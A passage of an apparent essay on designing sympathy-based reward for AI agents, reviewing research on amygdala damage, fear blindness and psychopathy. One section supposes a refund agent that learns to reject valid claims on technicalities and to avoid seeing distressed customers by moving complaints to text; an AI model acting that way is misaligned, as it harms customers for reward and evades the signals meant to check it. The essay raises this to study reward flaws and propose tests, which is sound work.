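The same participants, plus one more healthy player, also bought tickets for two raffle boxes whose payouts followed the same rules as the partners' returns. The patients learned to buy more from the good box, from 5.6 tickets in the first round to 9.8 in the last. With the losing box, healthy players cut their purchases from 7.7 tickets to 2.2, while the patients raised theirs from 4.6 to 7.6.

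Rosenberger and colleagues conclude that the learning problem is specific to social situations. Their results support this only for good outcomes, since the patients learned from a box that gave good returns but not from a generous partner. The patients did not learn from losses in either task, so their failure to respond to betrayal could be one case of a wider difficulty in learning from loss.

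The patients can also learn in some tasks that involve other people. In *Social and economic decision-making in Urbach-Wiethe Disease* (Fourie, 2020), six patients and 20 healthy people had to learn by trial and error which choices won or lost money, for themselves and for another player. The patients did about as well as the healthy group when choosing for the other player. Unlike Rosenberger's task, this one did not require them to learn whom to trust.

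Brain imaging of healthy people gives some support to the idea that the amygdala helps people learn from a partner's behaviour. Sladky, Riva and colleagues, in *Basolateral and central amygdala orchestrate how we learn whom to trust*, scanned 62 volunteers during a repeated trust game. The central amygdala was active while players planned an investment, and the basolateral amygdala was active while they evaluated the result. The basolateral activity came at about the right time if people learn whom to trust by comparing a partner's response with what they expected.

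### Refusing to sacrifice one person for many

In *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022) gave 50 written dilemmas to five patients with this damage and 11 healthy people. In the best-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone flips a switch that sends it toward one person instead. All 11 healthy participants would flip the switch, and none of the patients would.

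In dilemmas that involved sacrificing a life, the patients agreed to act 61 percentage points less often than the healthy participants. In moral dilemmas without such a sacrifice, the two groups did not reliably differ. It made no difference whether the patient's own life was at stake or whether the action meant touching the victim. The number of people saved didn't change their answers much either. No patient would let one person die to test a vaccine that could save millions, but all but one of the healthy participants would.

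The patients understood what would happen. Four of the five said afterwards that they could not make the sacrifice because it was too upsetting or painful, or because it "hurts too much". The fifth could give no reason beyond a feeling that it was the best thing to do.

Van Honk and colleagues interpret this by distinguishing model-free from model-based decisions. In a model-free decision, a person relies on a value learned for the action itself, such as a strong aversion to killing. In a model-based decision, the person predicts the action's outcome and evaluates it. The researchers propose that the basolateral amygdala supports model-based decisions, so patients with damage to it decide by their aversion to killing. Consistent with this, more than half the patients agreed to encourage a vaccine that would protect many people but make a few ill. That choice harms no particular person, so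 it provokes little of that aversion.

Many people without brain damage also refuse to kill one person to save others, so the patients' answers are not mistakes in themselves, but the number of lives at stake had strikingly little effect on them. The pattern is not unique to amygdala damage. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that people with damage to the hippocampus, a neighbouring structure important for memory, were also less willing to sacrifice one person for many.

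### Less generous to distant people

In earlier experiments, people with basolateral amygdala damage had been unusually generous in one and unusually reluctant to harm anyone in another. *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage* (Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues, 2025) found that they could also be less generous than other people.

They used a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide some money and the other has no say. The recipient can't send any money back, so the first player's expectations about the recipient's honesty don't matter. *Game Theory Paradigm*, a paper on using such games to study depression, points out that a trustee who has received the investor's money is in much the same position as the player dividing the money.

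Five patients and 16 healthy people each chose eight people at different social distances, from 1 (their closest friend or relative) to 100 (a random stranger), and decided how much to share with each. Everyone gave less to more distant people, but the patients' giving fell more steeply, and they gave less overall. They were about as generous as the healthy group to those closest to them, except for one patient who gave little to anyone. Differences in empathy, personality or social network size did not explain the result.

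In a follow-up that Kalenscher and van Honk began in November 2025, participants squeezed a handheld device to earn money for another person. Squeezing harder earned more, and participants didn't have to give up any money themselves. Nautilus reports that people without amygdala damage squeeze much harder for loved ones than for strangers. The patients squeezed as hard for strangers as for loved ones.

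### Falling back on simple strategies

In Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity*, Kalenscher offers one explanation for the results from the trust game, the moral dilemmas and the dictator game. He proposes that the basolateral amygdala helps people weigh their own interests against other people's based on the situation, including social norms and what they have learned to expect. People who can't do this fall back on simple default strategies, some of which may date from childhood. The default may be to assume that others are trustworthy in the trust game, never to harm anyone in the moral dilemmas, and to keep the money in the dictator game unless the recipient is someone very close to them.

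Fixed rules would produce flat investments over 52 rounds and answers to dilemmas that hardly depend on the number of lives saved, but they fit other results less well. The 2013 investors did not regard strangers as more trustworthy, so their default cannot have been a belief in other people's honesty. It might have been a habit of sending a lot of money, yet the patients in the repeated game sent only about half of what they had. Rosenberger and colleagues suggest that concern for reputation changes how people invest in repeated games with the same partner. If so, the patients were still taking into account whether they would meet their partner again.

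The dictator game results are harder to explain. The patients' giving depended more on social distance than other people's did, even though the patients supposedly cannot adjust to the social context. Kalenscher accounts for this by adding an exception for very close friends to the default. Explaining the squeezing task then seems to require another default, helping everyone equally. If researchers choose the default after seeing each result, the explanation can fit almost anything. It would be stronger if they predicted a patient's default in a new task beforehand.

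Another possibility is that some patients care more about the total amount of money than how it is divided. Doppelhofer, Hurlemann and colleagues (2021), in *Social motives in a patient with bilateral selective amygdala lesions*, tested one woman who was as prosocial as healthy people but cared more about increasing joint gains than reducing inequality. Investing in the trust game triples the money and squeezing harder creates more, while sharing in the dictator game only moves money between people. Someone who wanted the largest total would therefore invest generously and squeeze hard for others, but have little reason to share in the dictator game. However, we would also expect such a person to sacrifice one life to save five and to send both partners the maximum in the repeated game, and the South African patients did neither.

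None of the results suggests that the patients had stopped caring about others. In *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026), 21 people with amygdala damage repeatedly chose between describing a person's appearance and focusing on the person's feelings. They chose feelings 43% of the time, compared with 39% for people with other brain damage and 52% for healthy people, but these differences were not reliable. The patients had damage on one side only, so the result may not apply to people who have lost function on both sides.

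The evidence for a general theory of defaults is therefore mixed. Elizabeth Phelps, a Harvard psychologist who was not involved in the research, told Knowable Magazine that she finds the theory intriguing but is not fully convinced. The narrower finding, that the patients did not adjust their investments to how a partner treated them, is more direct and does not depend on the theory, but it comes from only five people. Most or all of them also took part in the other South African experiments.

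### A friend-or-enemy setting that stays put

The toy formula has no rule for how experience changes the friend-or-enemy setting, f. A simple one would move f part of the way toward the other person's latest behaviour:

new f = f + r × (g − f)

Here g is 1 if the person treated the agent well and −1 if they betrayed it, and r is the learning rate. Suppose f starts at 0.5 and r is 0.2. One betrayal lowers f to 0.2, and a second lowers it to −0.04, so the person no longer counts as a friend. If r is 0, f stays at 0.5 however often the person betrays the agent. The template from amygdala damage is an agent with a sensible starting f but a learning rate close to zero.

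After one friendly encounter, f would be 0.6 in the first agent and 0.5 in the second. Both would be friendly, so a short, pleasant test would not distinguish them. An interview might also fail to distinguish them if the agent resembled the patients who rated the selfish partner as less trustworthy but kept investing. Such an agent could correctly say that someone had cheated it and then cooperate with that person again.

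The difference can be hard to see in people's everyday lives too. Van Honk says of Maria, one of the South African women, "You talk to her, and you don't see anything wrong." She works, runs a household and is raising two teenage sons, and she was caring for two orphaned children when Kalenscher visited. Kalenscher thinks people can rely on her but might take advantage of her. But she made her partner leave some years ago because of his drinking, so she can act on bad experiences with someone she knows well.

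Byrnes has considered keeping f positive to prevent spite, but this might build in something like the same fault. If the designer fixed the size of f as well as its sign, betrayal would no longer affect how the agent felt about anyone, and the agent could be cautious only by using what it knew about people when choosing what to do. Letting f turn negative would avoid this, but the agent would then enjoy seeing a betrayer suffer. Alternatively, the designer could leave f alone and have betrayal raise the wariness term for the betrayer. The agent would still care about someone who had cheated it but would stop trusting them with money or passwords. We cannot tell from the trust game which of these changes the patients lacked, because any of them would lower an investment.

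To test for the fault, a developer could have the agent play many rounds with a partner who starts out fair and later turns hostile. Another partner should start out selfish and become generous, since the patients also failed to learn from good treatment. The developer would need to record how the agent treats each partner as well as what it says about them. A version without people, like the raffle, would help show whether the agent has trouble learning whom to trust or learning from losses of any kind.

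## Missed fear and sadness: concern that depends on a few cues

An agent can respond only to suffering that it notices. In the toy formula, sympathy depends on e, the estimate of how another person feels, and people get much of that estimate from faces. SM, the patient whose amygdala had calcified, had particular trouble recognizing fear because she didn't spontaneously look at people's eyes.

### SM and the eyes

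In the 1990s, SM could recognise happiness and disgust in photographs of faces but had great difficulty with fear. She knew what fear was, and could describe what frightens people and how they behave when afraid. When researchers asked her to draw fear, she drew someone cowering with their hair on end, but could not draw the face. *Fear and the human amygdala* (1995) found that people with amygdala damage on only one side of the brain did not have this difficulty recognising fear in faces.

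Ten years after first describing SM's difficulty, the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs and his colleagues explained it in *A mechanism for impaired fear recognition after amygdala damage* (2005). SM rarely looked at the eyes of any face. This mattered most for fear, because wide eyes are its clearest sign. When the researchers told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fear normally, but according to BioEd Online, they had to keep reminding her.

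Kennedy and Adolphs (2010), in *Impaired fixation to eyes following amygdala damage arises from abnormal bottom-up attention*, tracked the gaze of SM and five healthy women of about her age. SM looked at the eyes 26% of the time, close to the 22% expected by chance, while the other women averaged 64%. The gap was widest for the first look at each face, which landed on the eyes in 15% of SM's trials and 74% of the others'. The researchers then hid the face except for a small window that moved with the viewer's gaze, so everyone had to search for each feature. SM now looked at the eyes as much as the others did. This showed that she could seek out eyes deliberately, even though eyes in plain view did not attract her gaze.

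SM could therefore recognise fear in a face but did not tend to look for it. An examiner who began by telling her to look at the eyes would have found no impairment.

### Children who miss fear

Mark Dadds, a clinical psychologist, and his colleagues looked for the same pattern in children with callous-unemotional traits (low guilt, low concern for others and shallow emotion). They tested Sydney schoolboys, whose scores for these traits were typical of Australian children. Each boy saw a face for two seconds and picked an emotion from a list. Among the first 33 boys, those with more callous-unemotional traits were worse at recognising fear (a correlation of −0.52). They most often mistook it for disgust or a neutral expression.

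Another 65 boys went through the faces three times, looking wherever they liked the first time, at the eyes the second time and at the mouth the third. The correlation between callous-unemotional traits and fear recognition was −0.36 the first time, 0.05 when the boys looked at the eyes, and −0.24 when they looked at the mouth. Practice cannot explain why the correlation disappeared in the second round, because it returned in the third, when the boys had had the most practice. However, the high-scoring group was the top quarter of the sample, or only about 16 boys.

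Eye tracking gave similar results. *Reduced eye gaze explains "fear blindness" in childhood psychopathic traits* (2008) found that boys with high psychopathic traits looked at the eyes less than other boys. Among the boys with high traits, those who more often looked at the eyes first were better at recognising fear (correlation 0.50). *Emotion Recognition Deficits in Children and Adolescents with Psychopathic Traits* (Díaz-Vázquez, López-Romero and Romero, 2024) also describes reduced eye contact between boys with high callous-unemotional traits and their parents, so the pattern appears in real interactions as well as with photographs.

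In a later experiment, *Reflexive Gaze Shifts and Fear Recognition Deficits in Children with Callous-Unemotional Traits*, Muñoz Centifanti, Stickle and colleagues (2021) studied 73 young people at special schools in England. They showed each face for 150 milliseconds, too briefly for anyone to move their eyes while it was visible, and then recorded where the person's gaze jumped. Contrary to expectation, callous-unemotional traits did not predict fewer jumps toward the eyes of frightened faces, though young people with attention or conduct problems did make fewer. Young people with more callous-unemotional traits were worse at recognising fear when they were looking at the mouth as the face appeared, but this link was not reliably stronger than when they were looking at the eyes.

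Muñoz Centifanti and colleagues also ran a pilot with 34 young people in an American detention centre and repeatedly told some of them to look at the eyes. The improvement in fear recognition lasted for weeks and was largest in those with the most callous-unemotional traits. This is more encouraging than the Sydney result, where the benefit ended when the instruction stopped.

### Distress as a punishment

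In the 1990s, the psychologist James Blair proposed a reason why missing these expressions might matter. He drew on studies of animals that stop attacking when an opponent submits, as a dog does by baring its throat, and argued that a sad or frightened face has a similar effect on people. He called this the violence inhibition mechanism.

Suppose a child hits another child to get a toy, and the other child cries. The crying makes the first child uncomfortable, so they stop. After this happens several times, the first child starts to feel uncomfortable at the thought of hitting and holds back before anyone cries. A child who does not register the crying feels no such discomfort and learns only that hitting gets them the toy.

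Blair's mechanism resembles the punishing half of Byrnes's Sympathy Reward, but it needs only a few distress cues, so it is easier to build but also easier to get wrong.

SM's case is a problem for a simple version of Blair's theory. She missed fear in faces for years, but the researchers who studied her did not describe her as callous. The theory could still be right if she learned to avoid hurting people before the damage was complete, or learned it from other signs of distress, such as fearful posture, which she could recognise.

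### How selective the difficulty is

Blair's theory predicts trouble with fear and sadness in particular, while Dadds's account predicts wider trouble because people who look less at eyes will miss information about other emotions too.

The first meta-analysis, by Abigail Marsh and Blair in 2008, pooled 20 studies of antisocial groups. These groups had the clearest difficulty recognising fear and a smaller difficulty recognising sadness. Fear is a harder expression to recognise, which could not fully explain the result. But Díaz-Vázquez and colleagues point out that the level of psychopathic traits made no difference, so the result may have more to do with antisocial behaviour than with a lack of concern for others.

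Two later meta-analyses found trouble recognizing several emotions, not only fear and sadness. *Fear and Loathing in Psychopaths* (Wilson, Juodis and Porter, 2011) pooled 22 investigations, and *Not just fear and sadness* (Dawel, O'Kearney and colleagues, 2012) pooled 26 studies with 1,376 participants. Dawel and colleagues found the problem in voices as well as faces. The children and adolescents in their analysis had difficulty with every emotion, especially fear.

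In adults, the overall difference in recognizing facial emotions is small. *The effects of psychopathy on facial emotion recognition* (2025) combined 13 studies and found that people with high psychopathy scores did worse by 0.24 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.41). This means a random person from the high-scoring group would do worse than a random person from the comparison group about 57% of the time, rather than the 50% expected if there were no difference. The analysis pooled all the emotions, so it doesn't show whether the difference is larger for fear.

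Results for children are less consistent. Díaz-Vázquez and colleagues reviewed about 50 studies and called variability their main finding, though difficulty with several emotions was more common than difficulty with fear or sadness alone. Among children diagnosed with conduct disorder, most studies found that callous-unemotional traits made no difference. A few studies of children with behaviour problems found that those with more of these traits were better at recognising fear. By contrast, *Callous–Unemotional Traits and Emotion Perception Accuracy and Bias in Youths* linked these traits to lower accuracy in 293 middle-school students, especially for fearful and angry faces.

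The difficulty therefore extends beyond fear and sadness, even if fear is often the emotion most affected. The difference in adults is also so small that it is unlikely to explain much of why some people are callous, though it may still affect behaviour in some cases. The 2025 meta-analysis cites an experiment in which training young offenders to recognise anger, sadness and fear reduced the severity of their delinquency.

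### Looking, recognising and reacting

Most of these experiments ask people to name an emotion, but Blair's mechanism depends on their feeling discomfort. Someone could fail to be troubled by a frightened face because they did not look at the eyes, looked but did not recognise the fear, or recognised it but had little reaction.

SM's difficulty came from where she looked. The Sydney experiments suggest the same for some boys with callous-unemotional traits, but the English experiment found poorer recognition without the expected difference in gaze. An imaging study by Sebastian and colleagues (2013) suggests that the problem lies in the reaction to the face. In children with conduct problems and high callous-unemotional traits, drawing their gaze to the eyes of frightened faces did not increase the amygdala's response. If that response is part of what makes another person's fear unpleasant,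 telling these children where to look might help them name the fear without making them care about it.

Amygdala activity is an indirect measure of discomfort, though, and its link to callousness is uncertain. *Emotion processing in youths with conduct problems*, a meta-analysis of brain imaging studies, found a weaker response to frightened faces in the right amygdala of young people with conduct problems, but the response was unrelated to their callous-unemotional traits. The evidence that SM has a fault in attention is much stronger than the evidence for any single fault in these children.

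Age may also affect the results. In the review by Díaz-Vázquez and colleagues, nearly all the studies of children under 12 found some difference in emotion recognition, while several studies of adolescents found none. Perhaps some children learn to name expressions as they grow up but still don't react to them in the usual way. A naming test would then miss this unusual reaction in older children. It would also be a poor test of a designed agent, which could learn to label every emotion correctly even if none of those labels affected its reward.

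### A loss nobody sees

Suppose a designer builds Sympathy Reward from a detector for crying, frightened faces and shaky voices. The agent would be kind to anyone who showed those signs in front of it, but it would receive no punishment for harm that produced none of them.

Suppose this agent handles refunds for a travel company. It discovers that it can reject valid claims on a technicality, and it gets a reward of 1 for each rejection because the company saves money. A woman who paid £2,000 for a cancelled holiday files a claim through a web form, and the agent rejects it. She is at home and very upset, but the agent never sees her.

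With the same settings as before (w_S = 1, p = 1, f = 0.5, a = 2), the detector would give e = −3 if she were crying on a video call. Sympathy would be −3 and the total reward would be 1 − 3 = −2, so the agent would learn to stop rejecting valid claims. The web form contains no face or voice, so the detector gives e = 0 and the total reward is 1.

| How the agent meets the customer | Reward for the rejection | Sympathy | Total |
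|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Crying on a video call | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| Calm on a video call, equally upset | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Through a web form | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After a thousand such claims, customers have lost £2 million and the agent has learned to reject claims more readily. With the web form, the agent might also have failed to register that a person was involved, which would make p zero. But p is 1 for the calm customer on the video call, so the fault there must be in e. Making the agent more aware that each claim comes from a person would therefore not be enough to fix the problem.

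If asked, the agent could explain that people hate losing £2,000, much as SM could explain fear. That knowledge is in the learned part of the system and does not affect the reward. Byrnes's circuit, in which a belief alone can trigger punishment, would avoid this problem only if what it learned from visible distress carried over to distress the agent infers. The same risk applies to his suggestion that programmers search a trained network for its concepts of human feelings. If they identified "distress" using videos of people in tears, they might mistake the network's concept of visible crying for its concept of distress.

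People who show little distress would also get less protection. Most of the studies in the 2025 meta-analysis tested Western participants with Western sets of faces. A detector developed from similar material could underestimate suffering in people who express it differently, and the reward function would then give their suffering less weight.

Ordinary observation might not reveal the problem. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes notes that we learn how sympathetic someone is by watching them with a person who is suffering. If Alice is abroad while Bob suffers, we learn almost nothing about her sympathy from her failure to help. Developers who judged the refund agent by its conversations with upset customers would see it at its best. They would need to compare its decisions on equal losses when the customer's distress was visible and when it was hidden.

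### Looking away and tears on demand

The refund agent also has an incentive to avoid seeing distress. Suppose one appeal in ten leads to a video call with a crying customer, which carries a penalty of 3. Each appeal then carries an average penalty of 0.3, which the agent can avoid by sending an automatic reply or moving all complaints to text. Even if the agent never set out to ignore anyone, reinforcement would favour whichever habit led it to see fewer crying customers, whether or not they got their money back.

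Punishing the agent for believing that customers are suffering would help, but it would also give it a motive to avoid finding out, or to convince itself that they are insured. Byrnes suggests that people resist this motive partly because anxiety keeps their attention on a sufferer against their will, and that love and a general interest in people may have a similar effect. A designer who copied only Sympathy Reward would leave out these influences. As SM's difficulty shows, something also has to direct attention to the right place first.

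Narrow cues can also cause false positives. Byrnes's example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA. Byrnes considers this sympathy misplaced, though that depends on whether LaMDA had any feelings. A detector for crying faces could respond to an actor or a cartoon. A more sensitive detector would catch more real suffering but would probably also make more of these mistakes.

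Anyone who knew the cues could exploit them. A customer with a false claim could cry on a video call, and the agent would receive a penalty of 3 for refusing. If the refund budget were fixed, paying this customer could mean rejecting an honest claim made through the web form, and that rejection would carry no penalty. Learning that some customers fake their tears might help the agent predict who is lying, but refusing them would still trigger the detector's penalty.

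Better detection of fake emotion would solve only part of this problem. Byrnes points out that when other people care about your feelings, you have an incentive both to pretend to feel worse and to make yourself actually feel worse. A customer who had worked themselves into real distress over a false claim would pass even a perfect test of sincerity.

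## Psychopathy: understanding other people without caring about them

An agent could also recognise distress every time and still not care about it. Many people associate this with psychopathy, picturing someone who reads others well enough to charm and deceive them but is untroubled by their suffering. Research supports parts of that picture, but the brain evidence is much weaker than popular accounts suggest.

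### The condition and its measurement

*Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) defines psychopathy by deceitfulness, callousness, a reckless and irresponsible lifestyle, and repeated and varied crime. Most studies of offenders measure it with psychologist Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. A trained rater interviews the person, reads their files and scores 20 items from 0 to 2. Researchers often count a total of 30 or more as psychopathy, but the traits vary continuously and the threshold is a convention. Agreement between raters outside research is a separate problem.

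The items form two clusters. Factor 1 covers interpersonal and emotional traits, such as grandiosity, deceitfulness, shallow emotion and lack of empathy. Factor 2 covers impulsivity, irresponsibility and antisocial behaviour. Questionnaires for the general population often measure three traits instead: boldness, meanness and disinhibition. Factor 1 and meanness are the most relevant to a social drive, because a person can be impulsive or break the law for many reasons unrelated to how they feel about others.

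### Reading people and feeling with them

The usual claim is that people with psychopathy have ordinary cognitive empathy and reduced affective empathy. This would explain how they can understand what others think and want well enough to manipulate them, without minding the harm.

The evidence linking psychopathy to reduced affective empathy is fairly consistent. *Cold hearts and dark minds*, a 2025 meta-analysis, pooled 11 studies and found a correlation of −0.35 between the two. This accounts for only about 12% of the variation in affective empathy, so many people with high psychopathy scores have more of it than others with low scores. Part of the correlation arises because psychopathy scales count a lack of empathy as one of the traits.

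Results for cognitive empathy depend on how it is measured. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* (2026) used both a questionnaire and a performance test. People with more psychopathic traits rated their own cognitive empathy lower (a correlation of −0.55 after adjusting for age and gender) but did no worse on the test (−0.04). Their affective empathy was lower by both methods (−0.39 and −0.35). Perhaps people with these traits can work out what others feel but seldom bother to, and so rate their cognitive empathy as low.

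Studies of prisoners show a similar pattern. In *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates’ Cognitive Empathy* (2022), prisoners judged mental states from photographs of people's eyes, and their accuracy was unrelated to their overall psychopathy checklist scores. In *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (2026), men with high psychopathy scores reported less concern for others and less perspective-taking on questionnaires, but only the difference in concern remained when the researchers adjusted each measure for the other.

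Other evidence suggests that cognitive empathy is reduced too. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* (2024) cites two meta-analyses that found reductions in both kinds, with affective empathy slightly more affected. Gillespie and Abu-Akel (2025) also expected to find poorer mental-state inference, but in *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors* they found the reverse for meanness. Their 92 participants watched a 15-minute film and answered 45 questions about what the characters thought and felt. People higher in meanness made fewer mistakes, in particular fewer that came from reading too much into someone's behaviour. Most of the participants were young women with no psychiatric history, so the result may not apply to offenders.

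It is therefore too strong to say that cognitive empathy is "spared" in psychopathy. By most measures it is less affected than affective empathy, and on some tests it doesn't differ from that of people without psychopathy. Three experiments with offenders help explain why the results vary so much.

### Watching a hand get hurt

In 2013, Harma Meffert and her colleagues at the Social Brain Lab in the Netherlands scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 people without it. Participants first watched short clips of one person's hand touching another's in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. According to TherapyToronto's *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy*, Meffert asked them to watch the clips as they would one of their favourite films. In the second part, they watched with instructions to empathise. They also experienced the same kinds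 of touch themselves, so the researchers could compare each person's response to the clips with their response to being touched.

When participants watched freely, brain regions involved in one's own actions, emotions and sensations responded less in the group with psychopathy. Valeria Gazzola, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2013) that this difference almost entirely disappeared when participants tried to empathise. One interpretation is that people with psychopathy can respond to another person's pain but usually do not do so spontaneously.

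*Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, a review, calls the interpretation "somewhat speculative" because brain activity is only indirect evidence of what someone feels. The experiment had 18 people in one group, so it could also have missed a moderate difference that remained after the instruction. A later study, *Reduced Multivoxel Pattern Similarity of Vicarious Neural Pain Responses in Psychopathy*, gave some support. In it, 21 people from the community felt painful pressure and watched a live video of a stranger experiencing the same. Activity in the left anterior insula was less similar between the two situations in people with more psychopathic traits, but a prompt to empathise removed this relationship.

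A larger experiment suggests the opposite. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 prisoners while they looked at photographs of injuries, such as a finger caught in a door. The 37 men with the highest psychopathy scores had typical brain responses when they imagined the injury happening to themselves, but unusual responses when they imagined it happening to someone else. Across the prisoners, higher Factor 1 scores were associated with weaker activity in the amygdala and insula.

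The instructions may explain part of the disagreement. Decety's participants had to imagine an injury happening to someone else, which a person can do without trying to share the feeling, while Meffert's had to empathise. Decety's photographs also appeared for only 1.4 seconds each. But Decety's study had twice as many men with high scores, so Meffert's finding that the ability is nearly normal remains uncertain, while the reduced response without any instruction is better supported.

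### An avatar that sees fewer dots

Lindsey Drayton, Arielle Baskin-Sommers and Laurie Santos (2018) tested 106 male offenders on a task that required no emotion. Each man saw pictures of a room with dots on the walls and an avatar dressed as a prisoner. Before each picture, he was given a number and told whether to take his own viewpoint or the avatar's. He then judged whether that many dots were visible from that viewpoint.

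On some trials the man and the avatar could see the same dots. On others, the man might see two dots while the avatar, facing one wall, could see only one. Most people are slower when the two views differ, even when they only have to report what they see themselves. Psychologists call this slowing altercentric interference and often take it as a sign that people register another person's viewpoint without meaning to. If someone took 700 milliseconds when the views matched and 740 when they differed, the interference would be 40 milliseconds. In egocentric interference, a person's own view slows their report of what the avatar sees.

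Men with higher psychopathy scores had the usual egocentric interference but less altercentric interference. They could report the avatar's viewpoint accurately when the task required it, but the avatar distracted them less when they could ignore it. Those with the least altercentric interference tended to have more assault charges, according to Neuroscience News' *Psychopaths’ Disregard for Others is Not Automatic*. This correlation does not show that ignoring other people's viewpoints led to the assaults.

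The task may measure something less social than it appears to. Marshall, Gollwitzer and Santos (2018), in *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?*, found as much interference in a non-social condition as in a social one. If the same is true of the avatar task, men with psychopathy might just be better at ignoring any distracting cue. However, *Does interference between self and other perspectives in theory of mind tasks reflect a common underlying process?* found that altercentric interference was related to egocentric interference but not to tests of general self-control. This rules out one simple alternative but doesn't prove that the task measures perspective-taking.

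### Points lost and points gained

In *Passive avoidance learning in individuals with psychopathy* (2004), Blair, Mitchell and colleagues tested 19 people with psychopathy and 21 without on a simple game. A number appeared on a screen, and the player could press a key or do nothing. Pressing the key won 1, 700, 1,400 or 2,000 points for four of the numbers and lost the same amounts for four others. Each number appeared ten times, so players could learn by trial and error which ones to leave alone.

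Players made an omission error when they failed to press for a number that won points, and a passive avoidance error when they pressed for one that lost points. The two groups made similar numbers of omission errors, and both made fewer when the prize was larger. The group with psychopathy made more passive avoidance errors, and the size of the loss made little difference to them. Other players were much less likely to press for the numbers that lost the most points.

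People with psychopathy can still learn from punishment in some situations. *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders* (Newman and Kosson, 1986) reports an earlier experiment with 60 prisoners that used two versions of a similar game, one with both rewards and punishments and the other with punishments only. Men with psychopathy made more passive avoidance errors than the other prisoners in the first version but did as well as them in the second. The possibility of reward seems to have drawn their attention away from losses that they could otherwise learn to avoid.

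Byrnes suggests instead that people with psychopathy learn normally but find losses less unpleasant. He adds that some players may have cared more about having fun than about winning points. His explanation fits Blair's results well but Newman and Kosson's less well, because a general indifference to losses should also have appeared in the punishment-only game.

The game involved no other people, so it does not measure a social drive. The findings could still be relevant to one, such as Blair's violence inhibition mechanism. A child who gives little weight to unpleasant results while pursuing a reward might keep hitting another child even if bothered by the other child's tears.

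### What people can do and what they usually do

Christian Keysers and Gazzola, who led the laboratory where Meffert worked, distinguish the ability to empathise from the propensity to do so in *Dissociating the ability and propensity for empathy* (2014). Someone may be able to empathise when asked but seldom do so unprompted. Similarly, people at the Williams syndrome summer camp behaved differently with real strangers than in role play.

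Given this distinction, the claim that psychopaths understand other people but do not care about them needs qualifying. Drayton's results suggest that men with psychopathy also differ in their understanding, because they are less inclined than others to take someone's viewpoint, though they can when they need to. Meffert's results suggest that some of them can respond to another person's pain, so their capacity to care may not be missing altogether.

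The distinction between ability and propensity also helps to explain why tests of cognitive empathy give mixed results. A test in which participants see a pair of eyes and are asked what the person is feeling measures ability, because the question directs their attention to the feeling. A questionnaire about how often someone tries to see things from another's side comes closer to measuring propensity. The 2026 comparison of the two methods found the difference we would expect from this distinction, although self-reports have their own problems.

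Face-to-face interactions may be a better way to observe people's propensity to empathize. *Psychopathic traits are linked to a lack of physical and emotional connection* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of such interactions in which people with more psychopathic traits identified their partner's feelings accurately but shared them less.

To explain the low propensity, Byrnes suggests, without much confidence, that most people find it rewarding to think about what others think, do it constantly from childhood, and end up doing it automatically. Someone who gets little reward from it would not form the habit. In that case, the weak social drive comes first, and the missing interference in Drayton's task is one of its results. Drayton and colleagues propose roughly the opposite order, in which failing to take other viewpoints automatically may be a root of the callousness. Testing adults cannot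 easily settle this, because by then the habit and the drive have influenced each other for decades.

### The dispute over the brain and the diagnosis

Many accounts trace psychopathy to the amygdala or the frontal lobes, but several recent reviews find the evidence for this unreliable. If those accounts were right, an AGI designer could look at what those regions do and copy it more carefully.

Deming and colleagues gathered 77 functional and 24 structural brain imaging studies that looked for a link between psychopathy and the medial frontal cortex, the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Of 1,573 statistical tests, 85.4% found no significant link. The significant results were scattered across the region, whereas a consistent abnormality should have produced a cluster. Deming and colleagues note that the amygdala results are also less consistent than researchers had thought, citing a 2022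 review by Deming, Heilicher and Koenigs among others.

Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a philosopher of science at the University of Toronto Mississauga who co-wrote the 2024 review, adds that readers of the literature would hardly have known this. In *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem* (2025), he describes how he and his colleagues compared 38 studies of brain structure with 45 reviews of the field.

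| | Share of results that were null |
|---|---:|
| Original studies of brain structure (791 results) | 64.10% |
| The same kind of result as reported in reviews | 8.99% |
| Original results for the amygdala, from a 2022 study | 70.37% |
| Amygdala results as reported in focused reviews | 2.59% |

Nineteen of the 45 reviews mentioned no null results. Larsen allows that some reviewers may have missed these results by honest mistake, but the effect on a judge or prison psychologist who relied on the reviews would be the same. He also thinks drug use, medication or head injuries could explain many of the differences studies did find.

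He also criticizes the diagnosis itself. In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), he argues that people with the diagnosis are not meaningfully more violent than other offenders and do not reliably lack empathy or impulse control. He wants courts to stop using the diagnosis because it biases decisions about the people who receive it. *Why we may be looking at psychopathy all wrong* (City St George's, 2026) discusses a similar argument that psychopathy is a "zombie idea" that survives because it is useful to researchers, courts and storytellers rather than because it is well defined.

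A null result can mean that a study was too small to find a real effect. If psychopathy had no connection with the medial frontal cortex, and every test used the conventional 5% threshold, about 79 of the 1,573 tests would be significant by chance, but about 230 were. Studies with more statistical power also found null results slightly less often, as we would expect if there were a small real effect. However, the extra significant results are weak evidence, because many of the tests came from the same participants and journals tend to prefer positive findings.

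Pooling studies can also reveal patterns that single studies miss. *Functional neural correlates of psychopathy* (Deming and Koenigs, 2020) combined 25 studies and found some consistent differences in brain activity. But it found more amygdala activity during tasks, which is hard to reconcile with theories that attribute psychopathy to an underactive amygdala. The meta-analysis also excluded studies that looked only at chosen brain regions, which Deming and colleagues later acknowledged as a limitation.

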